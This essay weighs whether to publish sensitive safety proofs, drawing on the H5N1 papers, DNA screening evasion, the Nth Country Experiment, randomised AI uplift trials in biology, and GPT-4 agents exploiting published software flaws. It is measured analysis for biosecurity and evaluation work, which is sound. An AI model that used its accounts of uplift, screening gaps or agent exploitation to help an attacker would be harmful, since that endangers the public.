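In 2005, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences defended publishing a model of a poisoned milk supply by saying that a simple Google search would find everything useful to terrorists. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, replied that finding information on the internet doesn't show that it is harmless, and that thinking of an attack is an important part of carrying it out.

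An attacker has to know that a fact is worth looking for. Boyd cites a captured 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda. Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Information about such weapons had been in libraries for decades before those statements drew the group's attention to them.

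Attempts to hide information can also draw attention to it. In 2010, the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of a former intelligence officer's memoir, but dozens of advance copies had already gone out. Readers could compare these with the censored second printing to see which passages officials considered sensitive. The publicity also made the censored edition a bestseller. A developer should therefore decide what to leave out of a proof before circulating any draft.

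Public sources can also be wrong. Suppose five papers give five different values for a quantity, one of them is right, and testing each takes an attacker three months. The attacker will need three tests on average, or nine months. If a proof relies on the right value, an attacker who reads it can test that one first and save six months. The provenance table would show a public source for the value whether or not other sources disagree, so it should also record how many do.

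An unfamiliar language might once also have kept most attackers from using a source. Machine translation has removed much of this protection, so readers shouldn't add months to their estimate of search time because a paper is in Russian or Chinese.

Some knowledge has no written source. Technicians may know, for example, that a published method works only with a particular adjustment. A specialist reader who takes the adjustment for granted may conclude that the published method is sufficient, even though a newcomer would fail with it. If the document mentions the adjustment in passing, that mention could add more to public knowledge than the theorem does. Readers may also make the opposite mistake and treat a claim as new because they find no source for it, although everyone in the trade knows it.

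Boyd acknowledges that since 2001 people have published weaknesses in countless targets without terrorists exploiting them. He thinks this shouldn't reassure anyone, because one spectacular attack could change that. This seems too dismissive, since years without such attacks are some evidence that a lack of published weaknesses wasn't what held attackers back. They are only weak evidence, though, about rare attacks that could kill very large numbers of people.

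### The H5N1 review

The most closely documented expert reading of a dangerous result took place in 2011 and 2012, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each produced altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in humans.

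In late 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general result but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Keim writes in *The NSABB Recommendations* that the board heard from experts on influenza and public health and judged that the potential harm outweighed the benefits. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board could only advise the journals because it had no legal authority over them.

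Even the shortened papers would have revealed that H5N1 could adapt to spread this way between mammals, which nobody had known before. That knowledge might encourage an attacker to try, since a difficult search can become worthwhile once someone else is known to have succeeded. The board accepted this risk so that governments could prepare for a natural pandemic.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised both papers, and the board met again in March. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

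NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought Fouchier's paper would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could improve surveillance and vaccine planning, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. The minority thought some of the viruses appeared to have both properties, so the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that public health would benefit soon, and worried that surveillance teams might concentrate on the laboratory mutations and miss more important natural ones.

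The two sides disagreed about what the paper made possible before they weighed its benefits against its risks. The vote was 12 to 6 for publication, so if four of the majority had switched sides, it would have been 10 to 8 against.

The board asked whether someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk. This test doesn't measure marginal uplift, because a paper could pass or fail it regardless of what was already public. The board did note that both teams had used well-known techniques, which is relevant to that baseline, but its findings contain no estimate of how long a capable group would have needed without the papers.

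The reversal also may not reflect only a change in the board's view of the risk. One member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international system existed for giving the missing details to people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to run one. NSABB (2016) also mentions legal and logistical barriers to redaction. Some members may still have preferred partial publication but voted for full publication because they thought publishing nothing would be worse.

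Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it did. In a leaked letter described in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the board heard no unbiased review of whether people without great expertise could repeat the experiments, because the experts who addressed that question did similar research themselves and had a stake in the outcome. He also called the classified security briefing incomplete and said nobody involved in frontline surveillance had spoken about the claimed benefits.

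Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but the outlet also covered the official response in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health replied that some of his claims rested on misunderstandings and that he hadn't commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. His complaint about expertise applies to any panel, whoever was right about the officials' motives. A review needs at least one person who can judge what a less skilled reader could do and who gains nothing from publication.

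### The DNA screening study

Both sides of the board had called for a system of controlled access to sensitive research. Researchers led by Microsoft used one for a study much like the hypothetical case of the screening system. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested the software that makers of synthetic DNA use to check orders. They redesigned proteins of concern with openly available AI tools, and the software didn't reliably detect the new versions.

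The researchers worked with the software's developers on corrections before publishing. The corrected tools detected about 97% of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so they relied on computer predictions to judge which versions were likely to work.

Several groups shared the decisions about disclosure. The researchers and software developers judged whether the gap was real and how well the corrections closed it. The researchers then worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, to sort the data and code into tiers by hazard. *Science* agreed to publish the paper even though readers would have to apply for some of the material. IBBIS handles the applications. Its reviewers consider who is applying and why, and successful applicants sign agreements on how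 they will use the material.

This arrangement lets other scientists check the work without giving everyone the details, which solves much of the practical problem that defeated redaction in 2012. But it depends on experts putting each item in the right tier, and the researchers don't appear to have published an estimate of how much each item would help an attacker. Their AI tools were already public, so a skilled attacker might have found the gap independently. The paper also reveals to attackers that the gap existed, which is less serious once companies have installed the corrections. The exact threshold in the provenance table would be a harder case, because no software update could make it harmless.

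### What US policy says about public information

American policy on dual-use research (research that people could use for good or harm) gives little guidance on documents built from public facts. The definition the board used in 2012 covers research that "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, products, or technologies" that others could directly misapply. It doesn't exempt facts already in print or require a comparison with what an attacker could otherwise find.

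The federal government adopted a broader policy in May 2024, with a similar definition. A project needs the strictest review only if it involves certain biological agents or toxins and could reasonably produce certain kinds of experimental result. A developer who derived a world model from published papers, without laboratory work, would probably fall outside that review, even if the result greatly helped an attacker. The policy encourages institutions to watch for risks from purely computational work, but doesn't subject it to the same mandatory review. An executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the policy, so its details may change.

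Officials also have limited power to stop publication. Boyd quotes Donald Kennedy, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, pointing out that the government can't block a paper merely because it considers the findings sensitive. Unless the work is classified, the developer, the funder and the publisher usually decide whether to publish it.

### How reliable the readers are

Experts who agree on most claims may still disagree on nearly all the difficult ones. Suppose two readers each review 100 claims and flag 10 as sensitive, but only 4 of the claims are on both lists. They agree on 88 of the 100, which sounds reassuring. But if each had picked 10 claims at random, they would have agreed on 82 on average. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

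$$\kappa=\frac{0.88-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.33,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The disagreement also has practical consequences. The developer would withhold 16 claims if one reader's objection were enough, and 4 if both had to object.

A comparison with public sources can leave doubts even when several experts accept it. Boyd describes a mousepox paper that raised fears about viruses able to overcome vaccines. The journal published it partly because the crucial elements had already appeared elsewhere, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later called that decision appropriate. But Ian Ramshaw, one of the researchers, came to believe that the original research should never have started. He objected to the whole line of work, and comparing the finished paper with the literature could not have addressed that objection.

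Experts are also poor judges of what beginners can do. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long novices would take to complete a task. Experts underestimated the time by more than people with moderate experience did, and techniques meant to correct the bias didn't help them much.

This bias could raise or lower an estimate of uplift. An expert who thinks a novice could easily find and use the public sources will set the baseline too high and may underestimate what the document adds. But the same expert may assume that the novice could follow the document, which would make its effect look larger. Recent learners may stand in for novices better than experts do, and actual novices would be better still if the developer could safely show them the material.

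Expert forecasts about AI and biology can be far from measured results. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most specialists expected this after 2030, but tests showed that an existing model had already done it. A high score doesn't prove that a model helps people in practice, and a randomised trial with AI models from mid-2025 found no significant improvement in novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks. A panel can therefore fail to recognise a capability that already exists, or wrongly assume that a capability will be useful in practice.

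A developer can check its readers by adding claims to the table whose answers it already knows. For example, it could pay people to search for ten harmless facts, record how long they took, and ask the readers to estimate those times without seeing the results. If the readers guess two days for searches that took two months, the developer has reason to distrust their other estimates.

### When any one holder can publish

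Careful readers may still fail to prevent a harmful release if several groups have the same material. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Each group estimates for itself whether publication would do more good than harm, and any one of them can publish. The group that most overestimates the benefit is the most likely to publish, so the outcome reflects the most optimistic estimate rather than the typical one.

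Suppose publication would be harmful, and each group has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If $n$ groups decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1-(1-0.1)^n.$$

The chance that at least one group misjudges the harm and publishes is 10% with one group, 41% with five and 65% with ten. This can happen even if no group is reckless or selfish. In the earlier case, ten teams each published because they expected the others to, and they were right about their own effect. Here, one group is wrong about the harm.

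Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone than their own estimate suggests. They can share their reasoning with the other holders or defer to a collective decision. If ten groups voted and publication required at least six votes, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. That figure assumes the groups' errors are independent. Groups that trained in the same field and read the same literature may make the same mistake, in which case a vote gives much less protection.

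Letting any one reader block publication would instead stop too many harmless documents. If each of ten readers independently had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless document, it would have a 65% chance of being blocked. For most of the control plane's proof, a simple majority seems reasonable, since outside review could uncover faults that the developer can fix. For the screening system's exact threshold, which nobody could withdraw after publication, the developer might require approval from two-thirds of the readers. The 12-to-6 vote on Fouchier's paper would have just met that standard.

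## Controlled trials with and without the information

A controlled trial measures how much a document helps people by giving it to some and withholding it from others, whereas expert readers can only estimate this. The most similar existing trials tested AI systems and published descriptions of software flaws.

### How a trial isolates the document

The organisers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group may use any public source, while the treatment group also gets the document. Both groups attempt the same task in the same amount of time. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so a large difference in success is probably due to the document. The treatment group's success rate minus the control group's is an estimate of marginal uplift for that kind of actor on that task.

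Researchers can't ask participants to build a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, put safety first and want a task that stays harmless even if a beginner gets it wrong. They also want one that hardly anyone in the control arm can finish, because a trial can't show how much a document helps with a task that people complete without it. The task should resemble something a realistic attacker would need to do. It should divide into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and its result should be a measurement instead of an observer's opinion.

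The people who score the results shouldn't know which participants had the document, since that could affect how they score borderline cases. The organisers should also recruit separately at each level of skill and report each level's results, since an average could hide a large effect on one group.

If people in the control arm see the document, the arms become more alike and the trial will understate the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this contamination among the main threats to trials of AI, where control participants can easily open a chatbot at home. A proof is easier to keep from control participants than a chatbot is, but only if the trial takes place before the proof is published.

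### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, an American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran a famous test of the baseline alone, to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon from public information. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has released much of what is known about the project.

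David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished physics doctorates, began work in spring 1964. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could consult anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but had to avoid classified information. The committee overseeing them communicated with them only in writing, because they might have inferred from a specialist's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

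The project took about three years, roughly two years longer than the laboratory had expected, and the final design was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. Nobody built the device, but in April 1967 the laboratory held what the records call a "hypothetical test". James Frank, an experienced weapons designer there, later told the physicists that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its predicted power was of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

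The experiment had no second team with access to secret documents, so it didn't measure what any document would add. It does suggest that, for physicists like these, a leaked design would mainly have saved up to three years of work. Other people might have gained much more from one. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, and said these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had an advantage over the scientists who built the first bomb, because they knew one could be built. And a single success is consistent with a wide range of success rates for similar teams.

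The result also doesn't show whether the team could have built the weapon. The experimenters assumed that their imaginary country had factories, laboratories and a reactor. The report's estimate for a typical reactor and its processing plants was $60 million, with running costs of about $10 million a year and several hundred staff. Getting the nuclear material is still the most significant barrier.

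When the Department of Energy released the project's report, it removed every open publication from the bibliography. These works were already public, but the list would have shown the next team which ones to read, as the references in a safety proof might.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest published trial of hands-on biological work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps beginners. In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

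Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from different arms, so the people measuring the samples couldn't tell who had used AI.

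Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the central sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Other measures favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of a positive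 effect at 85.5%. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less weight than a planned one, but this one fits the step-by-step results.

The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed than did. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

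The trial also tested AI rather than a document, so it can't supply an uplift figure for a safety proof. Its most useful number for judging a proof is probably the control arm's 6.6%, since people had disagreed widely about what beginners could do with public sources. Even this figure depends on the setting, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one complete project.

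### Trials on computers and smaller laboratory trials

AI helps beginners much more when they can do the whole task at a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After adjustment for differences between people and problems, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On three of the four sets of problems that experts also tried, beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

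The one exception was a long virology design problem in which both arms received the scientific paper on which the problem was based. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with AI scored 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the hardest part of the task, which was searching the literature. If so, a well-chosen document can provide much of the help that an AI assistant does. But nobody attempted the problem without the paper, so the trial did not measure the paper's effect. The result is also less reliable than the others because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests.

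In the smaller laboratory trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a human protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised both figures.

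| Trial | People | What counted as success | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Completing one laboratory task in two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completing three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Correct answers to computer-based problems | About 5% | Over 17% |

Planning tasks fall somewhere between the two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gathers the main human trials in one table. In 2024, RAND compared 15 teams and OpenAI tested 100 biologists and students, and neither found a significant benefit from the AI of the time. In 2025, Anthropic reported that scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios are descriptive, with no significance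 test, but the trial still contributed to Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Opus 4.

None of the laboratory trials tested people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that such people may benefit more than beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If the same is true of a safety proof, a trial with beginners alone would miss the group most likely to gain. In a METR (2026) article on lessons from the Hong trial, one of the researchers who ran the trial calls for work on expert trials to begin now, and expects them to be substantially harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

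### Software flaws with and without their descriptions

The closest existing test of the effect of a single document comes from computer security, where public databases usually contain a short description of each flaw found in a product. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 real flaws and reproduced them on isolated machines. They asked an AI agent built on GPT-4 to exploit each flaw, first with its published description and then without it.

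With the descriptions, the agent succeeded on 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts, compared with one flaw (7%) without them. The descriptions therefore raised the success rate by 80 percentage points for an attacker that already had web search and other tools. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large, but 15 flaws are too few to measure it precisely. The true rate with descriptions could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

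The same experiment shows how much uplift depends on the reader. Fang and colleagues also gave the descriptions to nine weaker models, but these models couldn't act on them and exploited none of the flaws.

Part of the benefit came from knowing where to look. Without a description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but exploited only one of them. Knowing which flaw to attack was evidently not enough, so the descriptions must have supplied other details the agent needed. For the control plane, this suggests that stating only "the hardware keeps each program's memory separate" in an assumption list would help an attacker less than explaining how that assumption might fail. The comparison is rough because the five flaws the agent identified may not have been typical.

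Newer systems depend less on descriptions of flaws. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a follow-up study in which teams of agents exploited flaws that nobody had published. The flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox are further evidence. However, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the paired test with 2026 models, so it is unknown how far the 80-point gap has narrowed. It could be much smaller for simple flaws and still large for ones that require an unusual insight. Records of past attacks are better evidence than a benchmark of how often real attackers use such descriptions.

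### What a text can't carry

Physical work depends on tacit knowledge, which limits how much any document can help. Discussing the Nth Country Experiment, Frank thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer than facts, although many people after the Second World War believed that a few stolen pages could pass on the secret of the atomic bomb. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly describe skill, more than knowledge, as the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. In their early tests, an AI model gave confident instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no such button.

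The Hong trial only partly supports this view. Very few people in either arm completed the whole sequence, although they had eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Yet more than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because technicians usually learn it from a mentor. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Evidently, video can teach some tacit knowledge that written protocols convey badly. An assessor who relies on tacit knowledge as a barrier should therefore check whether anyone has already filmed the technique.

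A safety proof is a poor way to teach manual skills, so publishing the screening system's proof would leave most of the laboratory work as hard as before. This protection will weaken if automated laboratories or commercial services take over the manual work. The control plane has almost no such protection, because an attacker can carry out the whole attack on a computer.

### Designing a trial for the control plane

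A trial for the control plane could build on the cybersecurity programme described earlier, in which ARIA's red teams see everything. The developer would prepare test copies of the software, each with a weakness planted outside the part covered by the proof. Participants would have a week to make the software connect two devices that its policy keeps apart. All of them would have the product, its ordinary manuals, the public literature and good AI tools. Half would also receive the safety specification, threat model, assumption list and proof certificate. A program could record whether the forbidden connection occurred, so the scoring would be blind and objective.

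The developer should run the trial separately with students, working engineers and professional security testers. It could add a third arm that receives a shortened version of the documents. If the full version adds 15 percentage points to the success rate and the shortened one adds 3, the cuts remove most of the added risk. The developer would still need to ask auditors whether the shortened version lets them check the safety claim.

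Each person could work once with the documents and once without, so that differences in ability cancel out, but people can't forget a proof they have read. They would have to work without it first, in which case practice could be mistaken for uplift, or switch to a different product with its own documents. If they switched, one product might be easier to attack than the other. Randomly varying which product comes with its documents would deal with this second problem.

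The developer can rehearse the trial cheaply with AI agents. Fang and colleagues spent an average of $3.52 per attempt, so 870 attempts would cost about $3,000. However, running them all on one planted weakness would show only how one agent does on that weakness. The developer should test many weaknesses and judge how certain the result is by the number of weaknesses rather than the number of attempts.

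### A harmless stand-in for the screening system

The real documents for the screening system are too sensitive to give to trial participants, so the developer would need to write a stand-in document and task. For example, it could build a world model that predicts a harmless trait, such as how brightly a protein glows, and write a specification that rejects any protein above a certain brightness. The treatment arm would receive the model, specification and proof, and both arms would try to design a protein that glows but gets past the screen.

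The result would apply to the real documents only if the two cases were similar in relevant ways. Glowing proteins have a large, well-organised literature, so the control arm might do better than it would on an obscure hazard, and the trial would then understate uplift. But participants can test a harmless protein openly and order whatever they need, while an attacker would have to work in secret. Testing two or three traits would show how much the result depends on the choice of trait.

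Such a trial also measures only part of the route to harm. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their figure is a judgement about AI, not a measurement, but it seems right that the risk would rise less than the measured uplift, because an attacker must also complete steps that the trial leaves out.

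### AI help in both arms

An attacker today can use AI, so a trial that gave participants only a search engine would measure uplift from an outdated baseline. Both arms should have the same models, and the organisers should keep the versions fixed during the trial, or at least identical across the arms. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the Hong trial.

AI could make a document either more or less useful. The following invented success rates show both possibilities:

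| Help available | If AI replaces the document | If AI helps people use the document |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources only | 5% | 5% |
| Public sources and document | 15% | 7% |
| Public sources and AI | 14% | 10% |
| Public sources, AI and document | 16% | 30% |
| Document's uplift without AI | 10 points | 2 points |
| Document's uplift with AI | 2 points | 20 points |

A developer deciding whether to publish needs only the two arms with AI. Testing whether AI changes the document's effect requires all four arms, and detecting a change of the same size takes about four times as many people in total.

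Some trials use AI in both arms to compare models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which beginners planned a hypothetical biological attack with either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline for a company deciding whether to release a new model, because it is already available. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and it involved no laboratory work, so it provides little evidence about the size of any difference.

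People given AI don't always use it well. In several of Zhang and colleagues' problem sets, the models did better alone than with a beginner's help. In the Hong trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends publishing separate results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. For a proof, the developer should also give the document to an AI agent working alone, because a capable attacker might do the same.

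### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of participants succeed without the document and 10% succeed with it. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The terms $z_{\alpha/2}$ and $z_\beta$ set the tolerance for error. At a 5% two-sided significance level, there is a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$. At 80% power, there is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and $z_\beta=0.84$. With these values, the trial needs about 435 people per arm, or 870 altogether.

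*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. The table shows what both levels require:

| Success without the document | Success with it | People per arm at 5% significance | People per arm at 0.5% significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 | 3,930 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 740 |
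| 5% | 20% | 76 | 128 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 | 139 |

The stricter level reduces false alarms, which may not be the right priority here. If publishing a dangerous document would be the worse mistake, a developer may prefer to accept more false alarms for a better chance of detecting real uplift.

The table also shows a drawback of using a task that hardly anyone in the control arm can finish. Such a task works well if the document makes something nearly impossible fairly easy. But if the document only doubles a small chance of success, the trial will need thousands of people, whereas detecting an increase from 20% to 40% takes only 82 per arm. The developer should therefore run a small pilot to estimate the control arm's success rate before choosing the task or the size of the trial.

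Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and METR reports that it took four people more than a year. At that rate, a trial with 870 people would cost nearly $11 million, although some costs wouldn't grow with the number of participants. METR considers finding skilled organisers a greater obstacle than money.

Measuring progress and time can considerably reduce the number of participants needed. If a document shortens the average time to complete a step by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's times vary), about 63 people per arm would be enough to detect the difference. Measuring time would also capture savings in an attacker's effort, which success rates leave out. Nearly everyone has to finish the step, since people who give up have no completion time.

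Romero-Severson and colleagues reject the usual emphasis on statistical power. They argue that people vary too much and success is too hard to define for formal tests to make sense, and they prefer detailed records of where and how participants got help. Such records are a good way to learn which part of a document is dangerous. Watching ten people might show that nearly all of them turn to the rejected designs, which the developer could then remove. But the records can't show that the remaining uplift is small enough to accept.

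### Why a small trial that finds nothing is weak reassurance

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Suppose an assessor thinks a document is equally likely to double the success rate from 5% to 10% or to have no effect. With 50 people per arm, the trial would detect a doubling only about 15% of the time, so a null result would lower the assessor's probability of a doubling only from 50% to 47%. With 435 people per arm, a null result would lower it to 17%.

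A small treatment arm proves little, even if nobody in it succeeds. If none of ten people with the document completes the task, the true success rate for people like them could still be as high as 26%, which is too high to be reassuring when the hazard could kill thousands.

Real attackers may also do better than trial participants. METR suggests that people may need longer than a trial lasts to learn to use AI well, and that outsiders may spend months building better tools around a model. A published proof would stay available throughout that time, and somebody might write an easier guide to it. Attackers are also self-selected, and the most persistent may be quite unlike students paid by the hour. But participants have advantages too, including free materials and no fear of arrest, so a trial could either underestimate or overestimate what attackers would achieve.

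Reporting a confidence interval and comparing it with a limit chosen before the trial is more informative. The developer might decide to publish only if the interval rules out an uplift of 5 percentage points or more. If the control arm's success rate is 5% and the document adds nothing, a trial would need about 300 people per arm for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. Ruling out an uplift of one point would take about 7,500 per arm. The earlier example of a publication policy had a limit of 0.2 points for skilled groups that start with a 2% chance of success, which would take about 77,000 groups per arm to check. No trial will be that large, so a developer who wants a limit that strict will have to combine smaller trials of individual steps with other kinds of evidence.

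## What happened after vulnerabilities and proof assumptions were published

Attackers try to exploit published software flaws every day, so researchers can study the effects of disclosure by counting attacks. Some compare attacks on the same flaw before and after publication. Others compare flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately.

Both comparisons can mislead because the choice of which flaws to publish, and when, isn't random. A flaw may become public because attacks on it are already growing, and those attacks might have kept growing anyway. Security products also detect attacks much better once their makers know what to look for. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner, so attacks after publication partly reflect the effect of the patch.

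### Attacks on decoy machines

Victims don't notice or report every attack. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) avoids this problem by using records from 14 decoy computers. The decoys had no legitimate users, so attacks were easy to recognise. Arora and colleagues picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit them in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They recorded attacks on only 44 of the flaws.

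A decoy received an average of 0.55 attacks a day per secret flaw, 0.45 per public flaw without a patch, and 0.07 per flaw with a patch. These averages compare different flaws, and a few heavily attacked ones dominate them, so the slightly lower figure for public flaws without a patch doesn't show that publication reduces attacks. The researchers therefore measured how attacks changed from one period to the next, and subtracted the change for secret flaws from the change for published ones. By this method, publication added 0.74 attacks a day, and patching an already public flaw removed 0.48.

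The table behind these two estimates appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the effect of publication drops to about 0.25 attacks a day, and the effect of patching a known flaw is almost zero. Attacks varied so much that neither corrected figure is clearly different from zero.

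The paper's other models are inconclusive. In one, publication adds 0.11 attacks a day and a later patch adds another 0.17. In another, which accounts for the time since each event, a patch removes about 31 attacks a day, which is hard to take literally because the recorded averages were all below one.

Arora and colleagues also found that, on average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after when there was one. They infer that attackers learn from patches how to exploit a flaw. This is plausible, but the decoy records cover only about nine weeks out of 13 months, so they could have missed many first attacks.

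### Flaws that attackers already had

A "zero-day" attack exploits a flaw that isn't yet public. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for such attacks in data that the security company Symantec collected from 11 million computers. They started with malicious files that antivirus software had linked to known flaws, then searched old download records to see whether those files had appeared before the flaws became public.

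They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

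Some attackers had therefore learned of these flaws despite the secrecy, but secrecy had probably kept most of the flaws from most attackers. An expert asked whether attackers already knew about such a flaw could truthfully say yes, even though publishing it could still help thousands of other attackers. An estimate of counterfactual possession needs to cover how many attackers have the knowledge as well as whether any do.

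The 100,000-fold rise greatly overstates what publication can do in a typical case. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, which are different measures. They also studied only flaws for which somebody already had a working attack. Part of the rise may come from attackers who had kept a flaw secret and had little reason to hold back once it was public.

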